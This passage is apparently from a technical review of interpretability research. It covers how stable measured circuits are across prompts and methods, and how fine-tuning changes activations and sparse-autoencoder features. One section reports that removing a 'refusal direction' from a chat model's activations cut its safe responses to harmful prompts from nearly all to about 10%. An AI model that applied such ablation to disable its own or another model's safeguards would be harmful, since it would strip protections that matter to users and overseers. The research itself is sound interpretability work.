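A low overlap between the circuits of a base model and its fine-tuned version means little unless we know how much two circuits measured in the base model alone would overlap. A measured circuit depends on the model's weights, but also on the prompts, how the researcher corrupts them, the formula that scores the edges, and the cutoff score for keeping an edge. Changing any of these measurement choices can add or remove edges near the cutoff, even if the weights stay the same. Several studies from 2026 have measured the size of this effect.

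### The same model with different prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They first computed the exact effect of individual edges in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used EAP's estimates instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

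They then used EAP-IG to find circuits from many datasets for the same task. Some were resamples, drawn at random from the original dataset's prompts with repeats allowed. Others had newly generated prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the circuits' edges.

| Task | Model | Resampled prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 |
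| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Resampling probably gives the lower figures because each resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so it contains less information. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average under resampling is at least 0.8. Only one of the eight rows meets that threshold.

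Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. Méloux and colleagues found no marked overall effect of instruction tuning on stability. On the later-year task, however, the tuned model's circuits were clearly less repeatable than the base model's with new prompts (0.51 against 0.74) and more repeatable with paraphrased prompts (0.85 against 0.64). A baseline measured on the base model therefore can't replace one measured on the tuned model.

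Whole components are more repeatable than edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 between component-level EAP-IG circuits from three random seeds, across several model families. *CircuitSteer* (2026) measured both nodes and edges in Gemma-2-2B, with sparse autoencoder features as the nodes. Between two samples of prompts about toxicity, the node overlap was 0.86 and the edge overlap was 0.77; for sycophancy, they were 0.62 and 0.58.

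Part of this variation is estimation error that a better method can reduce. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, even if the activation changes where the gradient is small. Suppose the gradient is 4 in the first half of the path from corrupted to clean prompt and 0 in the second half, where the activation rises by 1 after staying constant. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 2 by the total change of 1 and gives a score of $2 \times 1 = 2$, although the change had no effect. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation change at that step and adds the results, which gives $4 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0$. In their tests, circuits from CEAP were at least as repeatable as those from EAP-IG, and often more so.

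Better estimates won't remove all the variation, because a model can use different edges for differently worded prompts. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject-verb sentence in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, each from different sentence templates, with almost no overlap between the groups. Researchers who word their prompts differently for the base and fine-tuned models could mistake this difference for an effect of training.

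### The same model with different methods

Méloux and colleagues also varied the analysis itself, producing 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small by combining different resampling methods, ways of aggregating scores over prompts, interventions, scoring methods and pruning rules. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the searches weren't picking edges at random, but just 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. According to the paper's text, 7 edges appeared in over 80% of the circuits, but its list of frequencies has 4 above 80% and 7 above 70%.

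Because that experiment changed everything at once, it can't show which choice matters most, and no single method consistently gave more similar circuits. A smaller comparison in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gives a better idea of how much each choice matters. On the later-year task, the circuits found with mean ablation and with patching from corrupted activations had an overlap of 0.57. Also taking the median score over prompts instead of the sum lowered the overlap to 0.09. On the indirect-object task, the biggest drop, to 0.07, involved a change of scoring method, while on subject-verb agreement no combination scored below 0.53. The most influential choice therefore depends on the task. These circuits also had only 3 to 33 edges, so a difference of one edge can lower the overlap noticeably. For example, two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75.

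In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried a much larger set of combinations of seven choices on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small: the discovery objective, the ablation method, the type of corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median similarity between pairs of circuits was only 0.04.

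Differences in circuit size account for much of that low figure. About a third of the circuits have 10 edges and more than a quarter have 10,000. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit, their similarity is 0.001.

Mahale therefore also tested whether the circuits lead to the same conclusion, using a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the computation is spread. Across all circuit sizes, two circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. When the circuits were the same size, their statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random sets of edges of that size.

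Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the comparison with random sets is less reassuring than it is on average, because the discovered circuits disagreed more often (43% to 57%) than the random sets did (0% to 14%). Large random sets nearly always lead to the same statement because they spread evenly through the model, so agreement at those sizes is weak evidence that a method has found anything.

The evaluation metric had the largest influence on the statements. Holding it constant lowered the overall disagreement rate from 73% to 59%, while holding the random seed constant, which selects the prompts, lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Circuit size depended mostly on the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt. This ranking comes from one model and one task, so it may not hold elsewhere.

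The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that divides the output's relevance layer by layer. Across five models and six tasks, the two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Comparing one paper's base circuit with another paper's fine-tuned circuit is therefore nearly useless unless both papers used the same method.

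### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges might still compute the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to give the next word. The task stays the same, but the words come from different frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC, a method that tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

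In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average edge similarity of 0.366. Circuits from separate samples of the same band scored only 0.385, so the low similarity between bands is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. The same-band circuits nonetheless had almost the same accuracy on each other's test data as on their own, with ratios of 0.990 to 1.017 across the five models.

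The edges found for only one band weren't specialised for that band either. Adding them to the edges common to all conditions raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band. In the four larger models, replacing the activations at the final position with those from a sequence in another band made the model give the other sequence's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both sequences came from the same band. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges.

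To check that the tests behind this negative result could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. The models had to either copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer memorised in training. Ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a clean separation in a toy model, but a pretrained model might mix two mechanisms in ways the tests would miss.

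Mahale disputes that different circuits are interchangeable. In that study, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, barely more than their accuracies alone would produce (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015). This conflicts only partly with *Many Circuits*, which kept the method fixed and changed the words. Mahale changed the method, including what replaces the ablated edges, and different replacements can cause errors on different examples even if the circuits work in the same way. A fine-tuning study that uses one method throughout is closer to *Many Circuits*, but its two models have different weights, so it has to test whether their circuits are interchangeable.

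### A worked baseline

Suppose a researcher finds circuits of 120 edges each. Two circuits from the base model, based on separate samples of prompts, share 90 edges. A base circuit and a fine-tuned one share 80. The similarities are

$$\frac{90}{150} = 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{80}{160} = 0.50$$

Of the 120 edges, 30 differ without any training and 40 differ after fine-tuning, a difference of only 10. A researcher who looked only at the second figure would report that fine-tuning replaced a third of the edges.

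The tuned model needs its own baseline, too. Let $p_e$ be the chance that edge $e$ appears in a base circuit and $q_e$ the chance that it appears in a tuned one. With independent samples, two base circuits share $\sum p_e^2$ edges on average, two tuned circuits share $\sum q_e^2$, and a mixed pair shares $\sum p_e q_e$. The surplus is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_e p_e^2 + \sum_e q_e^2\right) - \sum_e p_e q_e = \frac{1}{2}\sum_e (p_e - q_e)^2$$

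If two tuned circuits also share 90 edges, the surplus is 10. This could be because ten edges dropped out for good and ten others replaced them, or because 80 borderline edges each became 50 percentage points more or less likely to appear. If two tuned circuits share only 72 edges, the surplus falls to $81 - 80 = 1$. In that case, fine-tuning would have made the circuit harder to measure consistently but hardly changed which edges tend to be in it.

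Even a surplus of 10 could be chance if it comes from single pairs of circuits. In Méloux and colleagues' resampling of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, similarities between pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.13, more than the gap of 0.10 here. The researcher needs several circuits from each model, and can then shuffle the "base" and "tuned" labels to see how often a surplus this large arises by chance. If it rarely does, fine-tuning has changed which edges score highly. To test separately whether the model now computes its answer differently, the researcher can run only the base circuit's edges in the tuned model.

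Variation between prompt samples gives a sense of scale for changes after fine-tuning. A change no bigger than the one from swapping the prompts is weak evidence of a new mechanism. For this comparison, base-tuned pairs should also use separate samples, because shared prompts make the two circuits more alike and would hide part of the change. If the researcher uses identical prompts for both models instead, the baseline is 1, because EAP-IG gives the same circuit every time for the same model and prompts. Any difference must then come from training, but it only shows that training changed some scores.

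### Does the arithmetic study have a baseline?

The robustness check by Wang and colleagues comes close to providing one. They repeated the search on altered sums in both the base and the fine-tuned model. With 90% of the sums altered, the problems are nearly a new sample. But they did not compare the resulting edge similarities with the difference between the two models, which they measured with a different formula.

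The two measures can be converted. For circuits of equal size with similarity $J$, the edges that enter or leave, as a share of one circuit, come to

$$\frac{2(1-J)}{1+J}$$

A similarity of 0.60 therefore corresponds to a change of 50%. Wang and colleagues could compute this change for their altered sums and compare it with a direct before-and-after figure rather than with an average over successive checkpoints.

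Their claim that edges change two to three times as fast as nodes would still lack a baseline, because the robustness check covers only edges. The figures from *CircuitSteer* offer a rough comparison. Assuming circuits of equal size, they convert to changes of 27% for edges and 15% for nodes on toxicity, and 53% and 47% on sycophancy. Edges therefore changed 1.8 times as much as nodes on toxicity and 1.1 times as much on sycophancy, with no training between the two measurements, so some of the gap appears without fine-tuning. Circuits of autoencoder features may behave differently from circuits of heads, however, so these figures can't show how much of the ratio in Pythia comes from fine-tuning.

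### Which findings are affected

The doubt mainly concerns edge overlap, including the low similarities between autoregressive and diffusion models, but it also affects long lists of top components, such as the 50 compared in Mistral-7B. The stability figures from Chen, Chen and colleagues are the right kind of check, but they are correlations between rankings, so they can't be subtracted from a circuit distance.

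The results of direct interventions depend less on which borderline edges are included. Sampling noise can't plausibly explain the gap between Llama's box circuit and the random sets of heads that Prakash and colleagues tried. It also doesn't undermine the removal test by Kong and colleagues, because the edges they removed clearly mattered, even if another sample of prompts might give a somewhat different list of shared edges.

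However, random controls can't show that a circuit is specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, component circuits were very consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of the components in a single example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. For most tasks, ablating the recurring components did more damage than ablating random ones. But on average, ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks, which probably perform computations required for every task.

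Circuits of individual MLP neurons were specific to their task but varied widely between examples. Ablating a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's, but only 3.9% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning would therefore show low overlap almost regardless of what training did, while comparing whole components could show high overlap just because both circuits contain the parts that every task uses.

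A circuit for an unrelated task is therefore a useful second control for claims that components survive fine-tuning. Gupta and Gupta included such a circuit, for fact recall. Prakash and colleagues compared the box circuit only with random heads, so their result shows that fine-tuning kept heads the task depends on, but not how many of those heads are specific to tracking objects.

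## Changes in what components represent

To learn whether a component's activations carry different information after fine-tuning, researchers compare the activations directly, because comparing circuits can't show this. The results depend heavily on the choice of measure.

### Measures of similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activation vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

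Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Even when it is high, the change can be sizeable. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, their difference is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96} \approx 0.28$ times as long as either vector.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares patterns across many inputs. Researchers subtract each model's average activation and compute the earlier table of similarities between inputs, $H^\top H$, which gives $K$ for one model and $L$ for the other. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

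$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Like the tables, CKA ignores rotations. It comes out too high when there are few inputs, because two sets of random, unrelated activations score about $d/(d+n)$ for $n$ inputs in $d$ dimensions.

Neither measure shows what the change consists of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help, because many of its features have a recognisable meaning. Leaving out the encoder's own bias, it computes a list of features $z$ from an activation $h$:

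$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b$$

Here $b$ is a learned constant and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero, either by applying a threshold to each or by keeping only the largest few.

Two activations can have a cosine above 0.96 and share no active features. Suppose $b$ is $(10, 0, 0)$, feature A reads the second coordinate and feature B reads the third:

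| Model | Activation | After subtracting $b$ | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (10, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | (10, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 |

The raw cosine is $100/104$, or 0.962, because the large first coordinate dominates it. After the SAE removes that coordinate, the cosine between the two feature lists is 0.

Comparing features can also exaggerate a small change in activations. If feature A turns on only when the second coordinate exceeds 1.9, it is on for the activation $(10, 2, 0)$ and off for $(10, 1.8, 0)$, although their cosine similarity is 0.9998.

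An SAE trained on one model may lack features that exist only in the other. A crosscoder addresses this by learning a single dictionary from both models' activations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, use one in which each feature has a single activation but two decoder vectors, one for reconstructing each model. The relative lengths of these vectors show where the feature matters:

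$$R_k = \frac{\|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|}{\|d_k^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share feature $k$, a value near 1 means only the fine-tuned model has it, and a value near 0 means only the base model does. Because the ratio uses only lengths, a feature that points along $(1, 0)$ in one model and $(0, 1)$ in the other still counts as shared.

The training penalty can also make a shared feature look new. Crosscoder training charges each active feature for its activation multiplied by the lengths of its decoder vectors. Suppose a feature with activation $f$ should contribute an amount $a$ to one model. The decoder length $w$ that minimises

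$$(a - fw)^2 + \beta f w$$

is $(a - \beta/2)/f$, or zero if that is negative. With $\beta = 0.4$, a contribution of 0.15 in the base model gets a decoder of length zero, while a contribution of 2 in the fine-tuned model survives. The ratio is then 1 and the feature appears to be new, although fine-tuning only strengthened it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) deals with errors of this kind.

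### Similar activations, different features

The gap between raw activations and features also appears in real models. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and compared them with the starting model. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of further SFT. The SAEs came from the starting model and stayed fixed. The table gives average cosines on held-out examples, using the largest SAEs (262,144 features). The model has 26 layers.

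| Task | Training examples | Raw, layer 7 | SAE, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | SAE, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths word problems | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

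At layer 22, fine-tuning on tool calling changed the raw activations slightly more than fine-tuning on refusals did, but it changed the features much less. On the sentence task, more than half of the drop in feature similarity came within the first 400 examples, by which point the cosine similarity was 0.740.

These figures need a baseline, as edge overlap did. Random noise of the same size would also push some features across their thresholds, and Chopra doesn't report how much that would lower the SAE cosine. Subtracting the average activation before computing the raw cosine would also show how much of the gap comes from a common component, like the first coordinate in the example above.

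To find out what the updates consisted of, Chopra took the difference between the new and old activations at each token, subtracted the average difference, and used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of the remaining variation. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of that variation, depending on the task. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17% to 33%. The early change is therefore close to one-dimensional, while the later one is spread over many directions. However, a few tokens with unusually large activations could produce the same early pattern, and these figures exclude any shift common to every token.

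Chopra then moved the starting model's activations along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off. GPT-5.4-mini sorted the most affected features into seven groups. At layer 22, code-related features made up 40% of these features for the sentence task and 25% for the maths task, although neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that SFT disturbs features unrelated to the task it trains.

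These percentages are based on very few features. Each list contains the top ten features for each unusually disruptive direction, so 40% means four features out of ten and 25% means five out of twenty. Chopra's claim that safety training acts mainly on early layers has the same problem. It compares 30 affected features at layer 7 with 10 at layer 22, but every direction contributes ten features by design, so the 30 features come from three disruptive directions and the 10 from one. The share of features in each category also depends on the size of the SAE. For tool calling at layer 22, 43% of features seemed unrelated to any assistant skill with the smallest SAE and 12% with the largest.

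### Does the autoencoder fit the fine-tuned model?

An SAE trained on one model may fit another badly. If fine-tuning adds a direction that the SAE's dictionary lacks, the SAE has to approximate it with old features, which may describe it poorly. Chopra correctly argues that any change in a fixed SAE's features must reflect a real change in the activations, but the features could still misdescribe that change. Comparing the SAE's reconstruction errors on the old and new activations would help check for this, but Chopra does not report them.

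*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) seems to confirm the problem. The study trained LoRA versions of Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instruction examples, subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned ones, and passed the differences through SAEs made for the base model. At every layer tested, the reconstruction error was 1.1 to 2.5 times as large as the difference itself. SAEs trained on the differences reduced this ratio to between 0.34 and 0.65.

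But an SAE can reconstruct two activations perfectly and still reconstruct their difference badly. In the three-dimensional example above, the SAE reproduces $(10, 2, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 2)$ exactly. Given their difference, $(0, -2, 2)$, it activates only feature B, adds its constant, and returns $(10, 0, 2)$. The error is 3.6 times as long as the difference because the SAE adds a constant that the subtraction had cancelled and can't represent the $-2$, since features can't be negative. A relative error above 1 on the difference therefore doesn't prove that the SAE fits the activations poorly.

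Prasanth K also reports that features learned from the differences had an average cosine of only 0.07 with their closest match in the base dictionary. The best match among 16,384 random directions in a space of that size would have about the same cosine. The new features might point in new directions, or many of them might hardly have moved from their random starting values.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion weights, and tested how well they reconstructed whole activations in the chat versions. Switching from web text to conversations raised the share of variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better. The chat models had gone through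 both SFT and preference training, presumably on far more than Chopra's 2,000 examples, so a bad fit probably explains only a small part of Chopra's result.

An average over all tokens can still hide a bad fit where the models differ most. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked separately at tokens for which the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these they compared the reconstruction error with the squared distance between the two models:

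$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|x_{\text{chat}} - \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\|^2}{\|x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old SAE dictionary described the chat activation better than the base model's activation did. New directions could still account for some of the error, which was as high as 70%. Measuring the error on the same tokens in the base model would help distinguish new directions from the SAE's ordinary imprecision.

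The features active on these tokens had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.1 to 0.5 between the two models. Chopra thus observes much the same thing as Galichin and colleagues, that the dictionary of features stays fixed but different features are active. Chopra calls this hidden divergence, while Galichin and colleagues call it feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate.

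### Old features in new uses

Galichin and colleagues' main example of drift is refusal in Gemma-2-2B, where the chat model declines harmful requests but the base model doesn't. Earlier research found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. They computed this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They then tried to rebuild it from the base SAE's features, once using the 64 that responded most to harmful prompts in the chat model and once using the 64 that responded most in the base model. Only five features were in both sets.

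The chat version of the rebuilt direction changed the model's behavior much more than the base version did. When Galichin and colleagues removed the chat version from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, as it did when they removed the original direction. Removing the base version lowered the share only to about 70%. Adding the chat version made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the base version had almost no effect.

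This shows that the selected features capture something the chat model uses to refuse. It is weaker evidence that refusal consists only of old features. The rebuilt direction had a cosine of 0.51 with the original, so the 64 features account for $0.51^2$, or 26%, of its squared length. The dictionary has 65,536 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions, enough to partly approximate many directions, including a new one. Running the same procedure on a direction known to be new would show how much evidence a cosine of 0.51 provides. The chat model's prompts also included its usual conversation markers, while the base model's did not, so some of the drift may come from the format.

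Crosscoders do not rely on the base model's dictionary. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses them to study SFT on worked-out reasoning, which improves reasoning but severely damages general performance. It reports that this training repurposes features shared by the base and fine-tuned models and, separately, suppresses features that only the base model has. Blocking the gradients that change the shared features during training eliminated reasoning, while blocking those that change the base-only features preserved it. Reasoning therefore does not require suppressing the base-only features, which suggests that better training could avoid some of the damage.

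The finding about base-only features is the more informative of the two, because crosscoders usually classify most features as shared, so blocking the shared features may block most of what training can do. Blocking a random part of the update of the same size would show whether the shared features matter in particular. The researchers also strengthened the features they had identified as important for reasoning in the base model, but this improved its performance by only 3.46%.

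Other crosscoder studies find more features that appear to be new after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen models with SFT and with reinforcement learning on identical data. Most features were shared with the base model in both cases, but SFT quickly added many specialised ones, which stabilised early in training. SFT also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a common-sense test from 77.6% to 30.1%, compared with 76.1% after reinforcement learning. Both methods raised its score on a maths test from 40% to around 70%. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* reports reasoning features unique to Qwen models trained on another model's output. In a different reasoning model, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) found that features specific to the fine-tuned version were prominent among those that lower the probability of the word "wait".

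These results are evidence against the idea that SFT only reuses old features, but perhaps weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues train their crosscoders with a length penalty that can erase a weak feature from the base model's side, so some of the specialised features may be old ones that SFT strengthened.

### A shared representation with a new reader

A feature can also stay much the same while later components begin to use it differently. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) reports a clear case in Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it fine-tuned on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model backtracks, meaning that it stops partway through a solution, often writing "Wait", and tries another approach.

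Ward and colleagues had the base and fine-tuned models process the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking and subtracted the average over the full texts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either one to the fine-tuned model's activations, including the one computed from the base model, made it backtrack much more often. Adding them to the base model's activations produced no backtracking.

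The base model's direction doesn't directly raise the scores of words such as "wait", so it appears to represent something more abstract that later layers of the fine-tuned model turn into backtracking. The direction can't be the whole mechanism, because it is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and random noise also caused some backtracking. Still, a base model can have the right signal but lack the circuit that acts on it, which may help explain why the hybrids built by Venhoff and colleagues recovered so little of the benefit of this type of SFT.

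In one security classifier, by contrast, the meaning attached to some tokens changed while the route through the network stayed the same as in the base model. The model underwent continued pretraining before fine-tuning, so it is hard to attribute this to SFT.

### Represented but misread

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tried to separate changes in representation from changes in readout. Six open base models and their post-trained versions classified German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries as written by a human or an AI. The whole text is in the prompt, so the task doesn't require memorised facts.

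Laubrock uses the sensitivity measure $d'$ to score how well the models tell AI text from human text. A $d'$ of 0 is no better than chance. At 1, a model gives an AI text a higher "AI" score than a human text about 76% of the time, and below 0 it tends to give the human text the higher score. Linear probes on the activations did well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers mostly had a $d'$ close to 0 or negative, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average.

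For two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, the developers had released the version produced by SFT alone. On the textbook summaries, the decline happened at that stage. Laubrock exchanged activations between the base and SFT versions at layer 16 of 32, either at the tokens of the text or at the positions after it, which contain the question and the cue for the answer. Apertus gave these results:

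| Model receiving the activations | No exchange | Exchange at the text | Exchange after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| SFT | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

Replacing the SFT model's activations for the text with the base model's did not improve its judgments, but doing the same for the question and answer cue restored its performance almost completely. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By the middle of the network, then, the difference behind the worse judgments is at the question and answer cue, where the model uses information from the text.

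The representation of the text may still have changed. By layer 16, the later positions have already gathered information from the text, and exchanging the text's activations at that layer leaves that information in place. Laubrock repeated the exchange at other depths. In OLMo 2, exchanging the text's activations had no effect at any layer. In Apertus, moving them from the SFT model to the base model at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22% to 46% of the difference, so part of the change in Apertus involved how the model represents the text.

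Swapping whole blocks of layers between the base and SFT models also suggested that early layers had changed. This is model stitching without a trained map, which is possible here because both versions started from the same weights. Apertus scored 0.59 with its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the SFT model, and −0.50 with the sources reversed. Both scores lie outside the range of the two original models, so mixing the layers has effects of its own. Still, a change in the final layers alone could not produce this pattern.

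Laubrock also trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. At the text positions, this lowered $d'$ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, it lowered $d'$ by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many of the text probes were at their maximum score, which hides small changes, so the chats are the most informative case. The largest drop at the text positions in the chats was 0.16.

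CKA showed the same contrast but is less convincing by itself. In the three models with versions from each stage, CKA was at least 0.97 at the text positions, but random activations would score about 0.94 with 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so this upward bias is probably smaller. Laubrock still rightly relies on the contrast with the answer position, where the medians were 0.65 to 0.85.

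### When the representation changes too

The result was different on a second task, in which the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could perfectly separate true statements from false ones in every base model, but OLMo 2's own answers had a $d'$ of only 0.80, and Apertus's were worse than guessing, at −0.88. SFT raised $d'$ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the maximum, for Apertus.

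Laubrock applied a probe trained on simple statements to the negated statements in the base models, and it ranked them the wrong way round. It seemed to detect whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not", which may be what had gone wrong. After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

In OLMo 2, much of the improvement came from a better representation of the statement. Moving the SFT model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, although all the later layers and all the other positions still belonged to the base model. The base model's later layers could therefore already use the better representation correctly. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the change doesn't depend on the model having processed the question first.

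In Apertus, by contrast, the statement activations transferred at most 23% of the gain, while the positions after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. In two Gemma 3 models, the statement activations transferred at most 19% and 45%. These figures are less reliable because the base versions of both models gave only about a quarter or less of their probability to the two allowed answers. Similar improvements in behaviour can thus come from different mixtures of new representation and new readout.

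### Setting the readout by training

Laubrock then tested whether the training data determine the readout by fine-tuning copies of OLMo 2 with LoRA, each on 20,000 general conversations. Some copies were also trained on 1,994 judgments about whether news articles came from a human or an AI, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the resulting $d'$, averaged over three runs.

| Test texts | Conversations only | Random labels | Correct labels |
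|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' judgments of most texts but made their judgments of chats worse than guessing. Some signs of AI writing in news are signs of human writing in chats, so a model that applies the news criteria to chats tends to misjudge them. To check this explanation, Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's representations of news articles and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on word frequencies in the news predicted the answers less well. The fine-tuned models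 therefore seem to have learned to use a signal that the base model already represented.

The probes at the text positions transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss, except for a small loss on the textbook summaries after training with correct labels. At the answer position, the transfer loss on newspaper segments was 2.09 after training with correct labels and 0.86 after training with random ones. Training with random labels therefore changed the representation at the answer position considerably without teaching the model anything useful, so the size of a change there is a poor guide to its effect on the answers.

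The experiment doesn't explain why the official SFT made OLMo 2 worse at this task. A search of the official SFT data found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false but none to identify AI-written text, which fits the idea that SFT improves a readout when the data contain valid examples of the judgment. But the copies trained only on conversations did not decline as the official model did. Their training used about 2% of the official data and updated far fewer weights, either of which could be why.

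## Whether the largest internal changes are the ones that matter

Researchers often look for the effects of fine-tuning in the parts of a model that changed most. CircuitLoRA, for example, gives extra capacity to the layers whose edge scores changed most. But large changes may not be important. When Laubrock trained a model on random labels, the activations at the answer position changed considerably, although the model learned nothing useful. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured change and importance separately and compared them layer by layer.

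### Four models and six datasets

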